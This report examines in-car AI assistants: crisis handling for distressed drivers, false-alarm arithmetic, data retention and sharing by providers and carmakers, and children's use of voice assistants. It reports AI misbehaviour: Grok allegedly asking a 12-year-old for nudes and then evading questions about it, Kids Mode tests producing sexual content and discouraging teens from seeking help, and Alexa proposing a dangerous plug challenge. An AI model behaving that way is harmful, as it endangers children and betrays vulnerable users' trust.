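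The states also accuse OpenAI of fostering emotional dependence and misleading parents, according to The News International's *OpenAI sued by eight states over ChatGPT youth safety and mental health* (2026). OpenAI responded that it has "industry-leading age-specific protections", including parental controls and reminders to take breaks, and that no system can be perfect. Florida had sued in June and British Columbia in September. OpenAI also faces dozens of private suits.

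The states still have to prove these allegations. Even if they succeed, lawsuits focus on the worst cases and cannot show how common such conversations are. The claims concern ChatGPT in general, not its use in cars. They are relevant here mainly because the alleged mechanism, in which an agreeable chatbot gains a user's trust and then misuses it, could work in spoken conversation as well as in text.

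### When a suicidal driver is on the move

Suppose a woman driving home alone at 70 miles per hour tells her car that she doesn't want to be alive any more. She might be in immediate danger, or she might have had these thoughts for years with no intention of acting on them. The assistant can't see her face unless the car has a camera for that purpose, and if it works from a transcript, it may miss her tone of voice. It has roughly four options, which it can combine.

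The assistant could continue the conversation, which avoids making the driver feel that she has said something unacceptable. A calm question might also establish whether she is in danger now. But a painful conversation distracts her from driving, the connection may fail, and the assistant might say the wrong thing. Continuing for half an hour could also delay help from a person.

Suggesting a safe place to stop deals with the most immediate danger to the driver and everyone else on the road. The car can locate the next service station. Once she has parked, she can talk, cry or use a phone without having to steer. The risk is that she stops somewhere dangerous, such as the edge of a motorway, or ends up alone in an empty car park after the assistant has ended the conversation. The assistant should therefore suggest a specific, well-lit place with people nearby, and continue the conversation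 after she stops.

A crisis line connects a driver with a trained person. The ChatMind app in Kuta's trial redirected users to national helplines when it detected references to suicide or self-harm. In a car, the assistant would need to offer to place the call hands-free, because reading out a number is little use to someone who cannot write it down. The call would still distract her if the car were moving. She may also feel dismissed if the assistant mentions the helpline and then changes the subject.

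The fourth option is to alert a relative or the emergency services. Only this option could still bring help if she stopped answering, and a car can supply its location, which a typed chat may not. But alerting someone can also do the most damage. The assistant may have misunderstood her, the emergency contact may be the person she is afraid of, and the arrival of police could frighten her, after which she might never confide in the car or anyone else again.

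The assistant could sensibly start by acknowledging what she said in a sentence, then suggest a nearby place to stop, and then ask directly about suicide and offer to call a crisis line. If she refuses to stop and says she intends to act now, the case for alerting emergency services is much stronger. This order is a judgement based on the risks, not the result of a trial, and legal duties may also limit a company's choices.

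Replies written for a phone can be dangerous in a moving car. OpenAI published a model reply to a frightened user who believes that aircraft are stealing their thoughts. The reply includes instructions to name four things they can touch, put their feet firmly on the floor and, if in crisis, text a helpline. A driver who followed these instructions would take their feet off the pedals and pick up a phone. The reply is also more than 300 words long, which would take about two minutes to hear.

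Axios' *OpenAI to safeguard ChatGPT for teens and people in crisis* (2025) reports that OpenAI planned to make emergency services easier to reach and let users add trusted contacts. The company had also begun sending some conversations that showed acute distress to a more careful model. These are features of OpenAI's own service, so a car that uses an OpenAI model does not necessarily have them. Google warns about relying on Gemini for critical information, but that warning is not a crisis procedure. Before relying on any in-car assistant for help, a driver would need to find out from the carmaker whether it can place a crisis call, whom it might alert, and what happens without a signal.

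### Why most alerts could be false

All of these responses depend on detecting the danger, and even an accurate detector makes many mistakes when it looks for something rare. Suppose a million people use an assistant each week and 0.15% of them, or 1,500, are at risk of suicide. A hypothetical detector has 90% sensitivity, so it identifies 90% of those at risk, and 99% specificity, so it correctly ignores 99% of everyone else.

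| | At risk | Not at risk |
|---|---|---|
| Detector raises an alert | 1,350 | 9,985 |
| Detector stays silent | 150 | 988,515 |
| Total | 1,500 | 998,500 |

The detector raises 11,335 alerts, of which only 1,350, or about 12%, are correct. It wrongly flags 1% of people who are not at risk, but this group is so large that these false alerts outnumber the correct ones. It also misses 150 people who are at risk.

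The 0.15% is OpenAI's October 2025 estimate of the share of weekly ChatGPT users who had conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. It only approximates the share at risk, because some people in danger never mention it and OpenAI acknowledges that its detection produces false positives. The rate among drivers could also be much lower, since many only want directions. If it were a tenth as high, about 1% of the same detector's alerts would be correct.

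Clare's safety system may ask clarifying questions before it directs someone to a crisis service, and a second check like this can reduce false alarms. If, again using invented figures, the questions cleared 95% of the false alarms and kept 90% of the correct ones, about 1,215 correct alerts and 499 false ones would remain, so 71% would be correct. This assumes that people answer honestly. Schäfer and colleagues did not measure how often Clare's system missed a risk or raised a false alarm, and their analysis left out anyone who reported suicidal thoughts.

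People could also review the alerts, as with Kai. If each of the 11,335 alerts took ten minutes, reviewing them would require about 47 full-time staff for every million users. The reviewers would also have to work quickly. The researchers studying Clare reviewed transcripts twice a week, which is useful for improving the software but far too slow to help someone already on the motorway.

How many false alarms are acceptable depends on what an alert triggers. With the first detector, about seven people would set off a false alarm for every person at risk. Those seven might feel some awkwardness if the assistant only asks whether they are all right, but sending the police after them could lead to seven frightening roadside stops.

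## What the car and its suppliers record, and who can see it

Clinicians could review Kai's alerts only because the system showed them signs of what students had told it. A conversation with a car may also leave a record that other people can open, and the driver may never learn who they are.

Suppose a woman called Anna is driving to collect her two children from school at ten past three on Tuesday 1 December 2026. She tells the car, "I've been drinking every night since the divorce." She may only want to say it aloud, but her ex-husband, her insurer and a family court could all take an interest in it. The table lists the records her sentence could leave, though few systems would create all of them.

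| Possible record | Who might hold it | For how long | How Anna could remove it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sound of her voice | The assistant's provider | Months or years, depending on settings | Delete the conversation, if the provider has no separate copy |
| Transcript | The provider, and perhaps the car or a phone | As for the sound | Delete it from the account and the device |
| Saved memory, such as "is divorced" | The provider | Often until the user deletes it | Delete the memory as well as the conversation |
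| Inferred mood | The provider or carmaker | Often unclear | Ask the company, as there may be no setting |
| Time and place | The provider, the carmaker and its partners | Often unclear | Change location settings and ask each company |
| Driver profile | The carmaker and companies it shares data with | Often unclear | Ask each company |

### Gemini, Grok and the carmaker's own assistant

Google's terms are the most specific. According to ConductAtlas, a site that summarises companies' terms, Gemini's default retention period is 18 months, which users can reduce to three. If Anna has never changed the setting, her sentence stays in her account until June 2028. The legal information site Terms.Law says Google collects recordings as well as transcripts from Gemini Live, so someone might be able to hear her tone of voice.

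Deleting the conversation doesn't always erase it. Google has people review some conversations to improve Gemini. Google (2024) stated that it keeps the reviewed ones for up to three years, stored separately from the user's account, even if the user deletes their own copy. Terms.Law and ConductAtlas describe the same rule. If a reviewer had seen Anna's sentence, Google could still have it in late 2029.

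Before she leaves home, Anna could instead turn off the setting that saves her activity. In 2024 Google kept conversations for up to 72 hours even with this setting off, which for Anna would mean until Friday afternoon. Google probably still stores them for some time, since the privacy page that Google (2026) updated on 26 October has an entry on how long it retains them. The page also describes saved activity, a memory summary and Google's use of audio as separate settings, so changing one may leave the others unchanged. These terms cover Gemini in general and probably apply in the car too, since the driver uses the same Google account, but the carmaker may keep its own records.

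Conversations with Grok go to xAI. Tesla promises on its question-and-answer page that they stay anonymous to Tesla and aren't linked to the owner or the car. That promise doesn't cover xAI, which needs the words to answer them. In its 2025 terms, xAI promised to remove deleted conversations from its systems within 30 days unless it had legal or safety reasons to keep them. If Anna deleted hers that evening and no exception applied, it should be gone by New Year's Eve. If she had used guest mode, xAI would have no account to attach the conversation to, but she might have no way of finding it to delete it.

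The data that a carmaker's own assistant collects is harder to trace, because carmakers tend to write one privacy notice for everything the car collects. *What Are Cars Collecting?* (Moore, Yamagishi and colleagues) examined the US privacy policies of 17 manufacturers. It found that companies may collect sound from inside the cabin, often describing this vaguely or inconsistently, and that most share data with third parties. Ways to opt out were limited, complicated or available only in some regions. The policies also differed in how they treated passengers and people driving someone else's car.

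Carmakers are also unclear about how long they keep the data. *User Perceptions of Deceptive In-Vehicle Infotainment User Interfaces* (2026), a study of consent screens in cars, cites a report on 15 brands whose terms on keeping and sharing data were unclear. Anna might learn that the carmaker can record her without finding out when it will delete the recording.

Nissan was unusually frank in its privacy notice about the customer data it collects and shares. Mozilla, the organisation behind the Firefox browser, reviewed car brands' privacy notices in 2023, and the Los Angeles Times' *‘Wiretaps on wheels’* (2023) reports that Mozilla's researchers were astonished by the detail in Nissan's. The notice listed health diagnoses and sexual orientation among the sensitive information Nissan collects. It also allowed Nissan to share profiles reflecting a customer's "psychological trends" and "predispositions".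 Under wording that broad, a company could probably add Anna's remark to her profile.

### What notices and company statements leave open

A privacy notice shows what a company allows itself to do. Lawyers have good reason to list data the company might come across as well as data it wants, so Nissan's notice is not evidence that Nissan holds anyone's diagnosis.

*LADFA* (2026) used language models to map the flows of personal data described in the privacy policies of ten carmakers' phone apps. The My Honda+ policy produced the most complex map, with 510 connections between more than 200 points, and the My Renault policy produced the simplest. The number of points representing third parties ranged from none to 51. The maps cover only what the policies describe, so Renault's may be simpler because the company shares less data or because its policy leaves more out.

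A company can make an accurate public statement about data without telling drivers what they want to know. "Ford does not sell any connected vehicle data to brokers, period," the company said in ClickOnDetroit's *Consumer Reports* (2025). The next year, researchers found that the phone app for Lincoln, Ford's luxury brand, was sending outside companies each car's vehicle identification number (VIN), a unique code, together with the owner's location or email address. Ford's statement may still have been true, since passing data to an analytics supplier differs from selling it to a broker. But Anna would probably care more about where her data went than whether anyone had paid for it.

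### What researchers measured in September 2026

The Lincoln finding comes from a study that Northeastern University in Boston and the non-profit Consumer Reports published on 29 September 2026. The researchers examined the data that cars and apps sent, rather than reading policies. TechRadar's *'Nearly every automaker sent data to outside companies'* reports that they tested 21 recent vehicles from the American market, using Consumer Reports' own cars and test centre. They also tested 30 of the phone apps that manufacturers supply for managing the car.

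*New Cars Are Spying On You* (Clark, 2026) reports that 19 of the 21 vehicles contacted at least one third party over Wi-Fi. The third parties included advertising and tracking services, according to *Study finds many new cars share your data with third-party companies* (James, 2026). *Cars feeding data to tech companies* (Newsradio 95 WXTK, 2026) says every vehicle contacted one, but it is an AI-assisted summary, and the other reports agree on 19.

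The apps were worse, with 28 of the 30 sharing data with at least one advertising or analytics company and seven sending out identifying details such as a name, an email address or a precise location. *Automakers routinely share personally identifiable connected-car data with third parties, report says* (Smalley, 2026) identifies seven apps that sent vehicle identification numbers along with locations or email addresses: four from General Motors and one each from Honda, Nissan and Lincoln. On average, using the maker's phone app roughly doubled a car's exposure to advertising and tracking companies, and some apps added more than 20 outside contacts. A driver who never speaks to the assistant could therefore still reveal a good deal by unlocking the car with a phone.

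The largest recipients included Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Pinterest, Snap and Yahoo. Consumer Reports pointed out that many of these companies supply software to carmakers and also run the auctions in which advertisers bid to reach particular customers. Contact with one of them does not prove that it used the data for advertising, because a car that contacts Google, for example, might be fetching a map.

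The study provides very little evidence about conversations like Anna's. The findings that Consumer Reports and the press describe concern locations, VINs and other identifiers, not speech. The method was also badly suited to detecting speech. For the cars, the main result is a count of the outside companies contacted, which researchers can make even when encryption hides the content. Audio sent to a speech recognition server would look much like other encrypted traffic, and a test over Wi-Fi would miss it entirely if the car used its own mobile connection.

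Cars also produce plenty of other traffic that could hide conversation data. *The Role of Vehicles in Digital Forensic Investigations* (2026) describes a scan of a Tesla Model X's internal network that found 96 addresses. Much of the traffic used TLS, the standard encryption for internet connections. The Northeastern study therefore doesn't show that cars pass conversations to advertisers, but it doesn't rule that out either.

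Honda's response was the most concrete. According to Newsradio 95 WXTK, Honda told Amplitude, its analytics provider, to delete the location data it had received, and changed the HondaLink app to stop sending more. Several manufacturers explained that links in their apps open external web pages, where other companies can place trackers. Many also told Consumer Reports that their contracts bar some recipients from using or selling the data independently. These contracts may well limit what happens to the data, but drivers can't check whether they do.

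Car companies also argued that drivers had opted in. Consumer Reports replied that drivers often don't know what they are agreeing to, and that some manufacturers warn that the car may not work if they refuse. This objection is fair, since a driver who has just collected a new car and wants the map to work is unlikely to read the consent screen carefully first.

### What "anonymous" can mean

Tesla's promise about Grok could mean that Tesla never receives the conversations, or that it receives them without names attached. The distinction matters because Tesla once made nearly the same promise about its cars' cameras, saying that recordings would remain anonymous and would not be linked to the owner or the vehicle. In 2023, former employees told Reuters that staff had shared private clips from customers' cars with one another between 2019 and 2022. Some said the software they used could show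 where a clip was recorded. If a clip was recorded in a home garage, its location is usually enough to identify the garage's owner.

Speech is particularly hard to make anonymous. Speaker recognition software turns a voice sample into a list of numbers that describes how it sounds, then compares this with lists from other recordings. If a company had a recording of Anna calling customer services, it could in principle match her voice to the one in the car without knowing her name beforehand. There is no sign that Google or xAI does this with drivers, but any company that stores the audio could do it later, as could anyone who steals the recording.

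Turning speech into text removes the voice but keeps facts that could identify the speaker. Suppose a reviewer sees Anna's sentence without her name, but can tell that the car was near a certain primary school at ten past three. If the school has 300 families, one in ten has been through a recent divorce, and a third of those collect their children by car on Tuesdays, ten families remain. If the record also gives the make of car, there may be only one. These figures are invented, but someone who already knows Anna would need even less information to recognise her.

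Location data has the same weakness. If a car spends every night outside one house and stops at the same school each afternoon, those records identify its driver fairly well, even without the driver's name. Streetsblog USA (2023), reporting on Mozilla's review, notes that it can be "shockingly easy" to recover personal details from data that a company has anonymised and combined. Google separates reviewed conversations from the user's account, which is worth doing, but a story that only Anna could have told would still identify her.

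### Guessing a mood from a face or voice

Anna has just told the assistant she is in trouble, so it doesn't need special software to detect that. Emotion recognition software infers a person's feelings from their voice, face, body signals or behaviour, including feelings they have chosen not to mention.

To detect emotion in a face, the software finds the face in the camera image and tracks points such as the eyebrows and the corners of the mouth. A model trained on labelled pictures then gives each emotion a score. For a voice, the model uses features such as pitch, loudness, speed and pauses. The output might be a single word like "sad", or a set of numbers that changes every second.

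The labels used to train the software are a weak point because they usually come from people who looked at a picture or listened to a clip and chose the emotion that seemed to fit. The software therefore learns to predict what an onlooker would say, and onlookers are often wrong. In 2019 the psychologist Lisa Feldman Barrett and colleagues reviewed research on facial expressions and found that people scowl only about 30% of the time when they are angry. People also scowl for other reasons, such as concentration. Software that treated scowls as anger would miss most anger even if it detected every scowl, and it would mistake some concentrating drivers for angry ones.

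Emotions are also harder to read in a car. A driver facing a low sun squints, sunglasses hide the eyes, and tyre noise covers some of the voice. Anna might also smile at another parent in the car park a minute after her confession. Good results on posed photographs or studio recordings are therefore a poor guide to accuracy in a car.

Companies generally say they monitor the driver's face for safety. Streetsblog USA reports the argument that a camera aimed at the driver to detect fatigue can improve safety or violate privacy, depending on the rules for its use. The safety argument is strong for fatigue, because driving with closed eyes is immediately dangerous and a camera can detect it. The argument is weaker for sadness, which is harder to detect and has a less certain effect on driving.

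It also justifies much less storage than companies may want. A fatigue warning has to come within seconds, and nobody needs a record of it a month later. Storage makes mistakes more serious. If the car wrongly classifies Anna as angry and plays soothing music, she can turn the music off. If the same error is saved in a profile, she may never find out about it or be able to correct it.

### Partners, later owners, staff and intruders

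Anna's ex-husband may have the most interest in her drinking, and he might not need any technical skill to find out about it. If the car is still signed in to his Grok account, what Anna says on the way to school could appear in the synchronised history on his phone. People who share a car often share an account for convenience, and a couple who are separating may not get around to changing it while they deal with more urgent things.

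The maker's phone app can also reveal where a driver has been. Streetsblog USA describes how controlling partners can use boundary alerts, which notify the account holder when a car leaves a chosen area. The New York Times reported in 2023 that a Louisiana woman's husband tracked her Mercedes through the manufacturer's app after she left him. A court had given her sole use of the car, but Mercedes representatives told her that he would keep his access because he was the customer. The case concerned location, not speech, but an account that holds conversations could cause the same problem. The Electronic Privacy Information Center, an American campaign group, warns in *On the Road to Risk* that connected cars pose greater risks to people who are targets of domestic violence.

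A later owner or renter would mostly see what remains in the car itself. The renter in the Simon Fraser interviews who kept finding strangers' phones in the Bluetooth menu saw a mild example of this. A paired phone can leave other data behind besides its name. Northeastern University's *Automakers cleared in privacy lawsuit* discusses the risk to drivers' text messages and call logs after car companies won a case over them.

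*The Role of Vehicles in Digital Forensic Investigations* describes how evidence from a car may be spread across the vehicle, paired devices, cloud services and other companies, so investigators have to decide which to preserve first. The same spread would make it difficult for Anna to delete a conversation. A factory reset should clear the car but does not delete the conversation from xAI's servers, and deleting it from her account may not remove it from the car.

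Staff can have good reasons for access, such as reviewing replies or dealing with a fault, but the Tesla clips show that some will look at recordings for entertainment. Outsiders can also gain access through staff accounts. In January 2025 two security researchers, Sam Curry and Shubham Shah, reported that they had taken over an employee's account on a Subaru website meant for staff. With it, they could look up customers and see at least a year of their cars' locations. Subaru kept these records where anyone with such an account could see them. It fixed the flaw that allowed the takeover within a day of hearing about it.

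In December 2024 Der Spiegel reported that Volkswagen's software company had left data from about 800,000 electric cars exposed online, including precise locations for more than half of them. According to Streetsblog USA, 68% of the car companies in Mozilla's review had suffered a leak, hack or breach in the previous three years. None of these incidents is known to have exposed conversations with an AI assistant, and most happened before such assistants were widespread. But if a company stored conversations as carelessly as locations, an intruder would get something far more personal. Before any of these assistants could talk at length, Jen Caltrider, who led Mozilla's research, told Michigan Public (2023) that cars have microphones and people have sensitive conversations in them.

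### Why companies want to keep it

Honda sold its drivers' data for only 26 cents a car, according to the Mozilla Foundation's summary of a letter from two US senators. GM promoted its OnStar Smart Driver programme by promising theft alerts and service reminders, but did not tell drivers that data about their habits might go to a data broker. It also shared location data from the cars of people who had never joined. The resulting settlement with California cost GM more than $12 million.

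Subscriptions are a much better business. One that costs ten dollars a month brings in 26 cents in less than a day. In 2021 GM told investors that it was aiming for $20 billion to $25 billion a year from software and services by 2030. It was still far short in October 2025, when it reported about $2 billion in revenue over nine months from OnStar, its Super Cruise driver assistance system and other software, and roughly another $5 billion in deferred revenue, meaning money for services it had yet to provide. Carmakers are still keen on these services because they keep bringing in money after the car is sold.

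A talking assistant suits this business because it gives drivers a reason to keep paying for a data connection, and its long memory gives them a reason to stay with the brand. If Anna's assistant has stored what she told it about her divorce, her bad nights and her children's names, she would have to start again with a rival's. A company can therefore profit from keeping what she says without selling it. It can also use conversations to improve its models, which is the reason Google gives for having people review conversations.

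The documented sales to brokers involved driving and location data, so they are not evidence that carmakers sell what people confide in their cars. Carmakers still have an incentive to store these conversations, which remain available if the company later changes its terms or runs short of money.

### Ways to leave less behind

Engineers can reduce the records in several ways. The table applies three of them to Anna's sentence.

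| Remedy | What it prevents | Who might still find out |
|---|---|---|
| On-device processing | The words reaching a remote server | Anyone who can open a history stored in the car |
| Short retention | Someone finding the words months later | Anyone who looks before the deadline |
| Guest mode | The words appearing in an account's history | The provider, and anyone who recognises her from the details |

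Processing speech on the car's own computer gives the strongest protection, because a company can't leak or hand over words that never reached it. The small models that Mercedes-Benz plans to run in its North American cars could make this possible for some conversations. But the car could still upload a transcript later, so Anna could rely on this protection only if the manufacturer promised that her words would stay in the car and let outsiders check. Small models are also limited, so the most private assistant may be less helpful when she most needs a sensible reply.

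Encryption protects the words on the way to the server, but in an ordinary cloud service the language model needs unencrypted text to answer. End-to-end encryption allows only the people at each end to read a message, and ConductAtlas notes that Gemini messages don't have it. Such encryption would not hide Anna's words from the provider, because the provider's server is one end of her conversation.

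Deleting conversations quickly protects best against breaches. If a provider deletes everything after 72 hours, an intruder can find only the last three days of conversations. Short retention does little against an ex-husband who has access to the account and checks it the same evening. The exceptions matter as much as the deadline, since a provider could delete ordinary conversations after three days but keep reviewed ones for three years. Fast deletion also disadvantages anyone who wants the assistant to remember them, or who later needs to prove that it gave dangerous advice.

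Guest mode is most useful in a shared or rented car, where the greatest risk is that the next person opens the history. It conceals Anna's identity from that person far better than from xAI, which still receives what she says. Her location may also identify her if the assistant uses it to answer a question about the route.

Ford told ClickOnDetroit that its customers can turn off the car's connection completely or choose separately whether to share location, driving data and vehicle information. In 2023, Tesla owners could ask the company to stop collecting certain data, but they would lose voice commands and software updates, and Tesla's policy warned that the car might even become "inoperable", as CPO Magazine reported. On those terms, Anna would have to give up talking to the car to stop it collecting data.

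## Children talking to the car

Children in the back seat can start a conversation with the car's assistant using the same wake word as the driver, and the assistant may well answer as if the driver were speaking. The driver can look up the privacy settings before confiding in the car, but children probably won't.

A car's microphones pick up everyone in the cabin, whereas a phone usually has one user. The assistant typically runs on the account of the adult who set it up, so the age on the account doesn't reliably show how old the speaker is. In a Tesla in guest mode, the assistant may have no age information. Google offers a supervised version of Gemini for children under 13, but a child who talks through a parent's account probably gets the adult version. Children can also reach features that Google restricts to adults. For example, if a parent has switched on Personal Intelligence, a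 child who asks what Mum is doing on Thursday might hear about her hospital appointment.

Software can estimate a speaker's age from their voice, but it is likely to struggle most with teenagers, and a company would have to analyse every passenger's voice to use it. Children also reveal their age when they mention a teacher or a tenth birthday, but this helps only if engineers have designed the assistant to act on such remarks.

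A child with a chatbot on a phone may be alone with it in a bedroom for hours. Cars have the advantage that an adult is usually within earshot. The main exceptions are when a child waits in the car while a parent pays for petrol and when a teenager drives alone.

### The Toronto case

In October 2025, shortly after Grok reached Teslas in Canada, the journalist Farah Nasser was driving home from school in Toronto with her 12-year-old son, her 10-year-old daughter and her daughter's friend, also 10. Grok had earlier given her son an ordinary answer about the sugar in his sister's dessert, according to Accardi in *Tesla’s Dashboard Grok AI Makes An Inappropriate Request To Kids*. The children asked it whether Cristiano Ronaldo or Lionel Messi was the better footballer. Within minutes, Nasser said, Grok asked her son to send it nude pictures.

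Nasser was driving, so she didn't record this. Daily Hive's *Canadian journalist calls out Grok AI chatbot for NSFW request* reports that she parked in the garage, sent the children indoors and then filmed herself questioning Grok.

| | What Nasser reported | What Nasser filmed |
|---|---|---|
| Who was talking to Grok | The children, while she drove | Nasser, alone in the parked car |
| Grok's key words | "Why don't you send me some nudes?" | "A nude, probably", when she asked what it had wanted her to send |
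| Evidence | Her account | A video she posted on TikTok |

The video makes Nasser's account more believable, because Grok brought up nudity in reply to a question that didn't mention it. But it does not prove that the first remark happened. Her question implied that Grok had requested something, and a language model asked about an earlier request may produce a likely answer whether or not it made one. Grok's other replies were no more reliable, since it also blamed an "evil twin" and suggested it had meant to ask for a newt.

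The video also shows that telling Grok about a child did not make it behave more carefully, whatever happened on the drive home. Nasser told Grok that it had been talking to a 10-year-old (most reports say the request was to her 12-year-old son). Grok denied it, made a joke about role-play and carried on in the same tone.

News reports disagree about the settings. IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk's AI Chatbot Grok Accused of Asking Nudes From Minor* states that child-safe settings were on. CBC News originally reported that both the "not safe for work" (NSFW) setting and Kids Mode were off, according to Accardi and MobileSyrup's *Elon Musk’s Grok AI reportedly asked Toronto boy to send nudes*. Nasser also told BroBible (*‘WARNING Parents’: Kids Debate Messi Vs. Ronaldo In A Tesla*) that NSFW was off and that they weren't using the Unhinged mode. IBTimes UK probably assumed that child-safe settings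 were on because NSFW was off. A parent could easily make the same mistake, because turning off NSFW sounds as though it should make the chatbot safe for children.

Nasser's son had chosen a persona called Gork, which the menu described only as a "lazy male". She told CBC that a label such as "R-rated" would have kept him from pressing the button. Labels matter more in a car than on a phone, because a driver can't safely check what a child in the passenger seat has selected.

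CBC asked xAI for comment and, like Daily Hive, received what appeared to be an automatic reply, "Legacy media lies". Tesla did not respond to CBC. xAI's policy is that Grok is not directed at children under 13 and that older teenagers need a parent's permission, which made Nasser's son too young to use it. The reports do not mention an age check in the car.

CBC could not verify the conversation. The case also appears in the OECD's incident database as *Tesla Grok AI Chatbot Solicits Nudes from 12-Year-Old in Toronto*, an entry with AI-generated text. All these accounts go back to Nasser, so they count as one report.

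If her account is accurate, a child could hear a sexual request from a car's assistant even with adult content turned off. One case doesn't show how often this happens, whether Kids Mode would have prevented it, or whether Gemini has the same fault. But it would matter even if it were rare. If it happened in one conversation in 100,000, a reviewer who tried the assistant for an afternoon would almost certainly miss it, but a million conversations with children would produce about ten cases.

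### Tests of Kids Mode

*Grok and @grok on X*, by Common Sense Media, an American non-profit that rates media for families, contains the most detailed tests of Grok's protections for minors. The tests used accounts for ages 13 to 17 and covered the phone app, the website and Grok's account on the social network X, but not cars. Users who told the app they were under 18 got ordinary chat, two children's voice modes (Story Time and Trivia Game) and a red panda character called Good Rudi. The website didn't ask users' ages.

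Grok's Kids Mode did not reliably block unsuitable material. With it on, Grok still produced sexually violent language and detailed explanations of dangerous ideas. In one reply to a tester with a 14-year-old's account, it described sexual assault as "regret sex". The companion Good Rudi became less safe as conversations went on, eventually speaking as adult characters and producing explicit content. A parent who listened only to the first few minutes would have missed this, which is a particular problem on long drives.

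Grok also handled confidences badly. When a tester posing as a 14-year-old mentioned tiredness and trouble concentrating, it suggested ADHD, mania or anxiety. When testers were reluctant to talk to adults about their mental health, it supported their reluctance, and it directed them to help only when they mentioned self-harm very explicitly. When a user complained about parents who were "always on my back", it answered, "Move out. Get a P.O. box" (Education Week, 2026). Most teenagers would recognise this as a joke, but one who was testing whether it was safe to say more about home might well decide that it wasn't.

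Robbie Torney, who leads AI assessments at Common Sense Media, said Grok was "among the worst we've seen" (Common Sense Media, 2026). The online assessment describes individual failures but doesn't give a failure rate, and testers who look for failures will find more than most families do. The results are still a fair criticism of Grok's Kids Mode, because some children will say the most outrageous thing they can think of to see what happens.

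Those tests took place in January 2026, and xAI began putting a new model into Teslas that June. Apple's age rating for the Grok app has since gone from 13+ to 16+, according to Protect Young Eyes' *Grok App Review*, but an app store rating doesn't stop a child using Grok in a car. In February, The Independent's list of voices for British Teslas did not include Gork. Tesla may have withdrawn it or never offered it there.

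Tessie's *Version 2026.20* (2026), a copy of Tesla's release notes, describes new parental controls, introduced in May, that can block the web browser, the video apps (Theater) and the games (Arcade). Tesla's *Safety & Security Settings*, from the Model X manual, lists the same three, along with a speed cap and a notification when someone drives the car after 11 p.m. Grok, the car's assistant, isn't on the list, so a parent can put the games behind a PIN but apparently can't use these controls to block the assistant.

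In November two state attorneys general sued several of Elon Musk's companies. Scripps News' *Lawsuits allege Musk’s Grok AI had 'spicy mode' built to produce nudity* (2026) reports that the cases concern sexualised images, not conversations in cars. None of these developments included a new test of Kids Mode, so it is unclear whether it now works better.

### Google's warnings to parents

Google warns on its Android Auto help page that Gemini is available to anyone in the vehicle, including children, who may hear unsuitable content. For cars with Google built in, it adds that its filters "aren't perfect" and that using Gemini with children in the car is "at your own risk". Parents can turn Gemini off in the settings, which Google asks them to do while parked.

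These warnings are honest, but they leave most of the responsibility to parents. A parent who hears a bad answer while driving can say "Stop" to end a Live conversation, but should wait until they can safely pull over to turn Gemini off. Parents are also unlikely to read a help page about an assistant that arrived in a software update and already seems to work.

Google also advises parents to remind children that Gemini is an AI tool, not a person. This might discourage a child from thinking that Gemini cares about them, but it could also make them more willing to confide. In the experiment by Gratch and colleagues described earlier, adults were less afraid of being judged when they believed that no person was involved. If children react the same way, they may take "it's only a computer" to mean that what they say will stay secret. Parents could also tell children that the company may keep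 what they say and that other people might hear it.

### What children tell machines

Surveys about chatbots in general, rather than those in cars, suggest that a substantial minority of young people confide in AI. In 2025 Common Sense Media surveyed 1,060 American teenagers aged 13 to 17 about AI companions. Of those who had used one, about a third had chosen to discuss something important or serious with it instead of with a person, and about a third had felt uncomfortable with something it said or did.

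Internet Matters, a British online safety charity, surveyed 1,000 children aged 9 to 17 in the same year. Among those who used chatbots, 35% said that talking to one was like talking to a friend, and 12% said they used them because they had nobody else to talk to. In a third survey, published in *JAMA Network Open* in 2025, McBain and colleagues asked 1,058 Americans aged 12 to 21 whether they had used generative AI for advice when they felt sad, angry or nervous. About 13% had, and 93% of those found the advice helpful, though this doesn't show that the advice was good.

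The surveys rely on what young people say they do, but *Can Robots Help in the Evaluation of Mental Wellbeing in Children?*, a 2022 University of Cambridge study, reports what children told a machine. Abbasi, Gunes and colleagues gave 28 children aged 8 to 13 a 45-minute session with Nao, a humanoid robot about 60 centimetres tall. The robot asked about happy and sad memories from the past week, then gave them standard questionnaires on mood and anxiety. Children who might have had problems with their mental wellbeing gave more negative answers to the robot than they or their parents had given in earlier questionnaires.

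The researchers suggested that the robot had helped these children reveal how they really felt. That is encouraging for the idea of a machine as a first step towards help, but the robot asked the questions, and a parent and members of the research team watched from the next room and could act on the answers. In a car, the child would usually have to raise the subject, and the assistant might respond with a few kind words and a suggestion to play a game. The study included only 28 children, and no adult asked the same questions for comparison, so it can't show that children confide more in a robot than in a sympathetic person.

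A parent in the front seat could play a similar role to the adults in the next room. Suppose a nine-year-old girl asks the car what to do when your best friend stops sitting with you at lunch. She may want the assistant's advice, or this may be the only way she can manage to tell her father. If he hears her and asks about it at bedtime, the assistant has been useful even if its answer was poor.

Entertainment is the more ordinary benefit. Carwow's *Tesla’s Grok is the best AI assistant I’ve ever used* found that Grok's story and trivia modes worked "reasonably well" to keep children occupied. A quiet back seat probably helps the driver too. These modes don't need a child's real name, school or feelings, so a carmaker could offer them without persistent memory and lose very little.

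Misplaced trust can be dangerous even when a child asks for a game. In 2021 a 10-year-old American girl asked Amazon's voice assistant, Alexa, for a challenge, and it suggested touching a coin to the exposed prongs of a half-inserted plug. Amazon said it had fixed the error. The girl's mother was there and told her not to do it. Nasser was also present when her son used Grok, so both mothers could tell their children straight away that the machine was wrong. A 16-year-old alone in the family car has nobody to do that, and may ask about something much harder to check, such as whether a boyfriend's behaviour is normal.

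### When a child is afraid of a parent

Suppose a nine-year-old boy is waiting in the car while his father pays for petrol. He tells the assistant that he doesn't want to go home because his dad hits him. The father owns the car, and the assistant runs on his account.

If the assistant only offers sympathy and goes back to the trivia game, the boy may conclude that telling someone makes no difference, and he might not try again for years. Even if the company never decides to notify anyone, it could expose him by saving the conversation. His words would then be in his father's history that evening, perhaps under a title that describes them.

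Notifying the account holder would be worse in this case, because the account holder is the father he fears. The father might punish him, make him take back what he said, or stop him seeing a teacher or grandparent who could help. The NSPCC, a British children's charity, advises adults not to confront an alleged abuser about what a child has told them, because it could make things much worse for the child. An automatic alert would have much the same effect. In the US government's annual *Child Maltreatment* reports, roughly three-quarters of known perpetrators are parents of the child, so this situation is common among children who disclose abuse.

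Telling a parent is often right. In 2025 OpenAI introduced parental controls for ChatGPT that can alert a parent when a linked teenager shows signs of serious distress. Such an alert could save the life of a suicidal teenager with a loving family. Telling a parent would also help a child who was afraid of a coach, a classmate or the other parent. But the software may not know how the account owner is related to the child, or whom the child means by "he". The child might also be repeating a line from an audiobook, or be angry because his father refused to buy him sweets.

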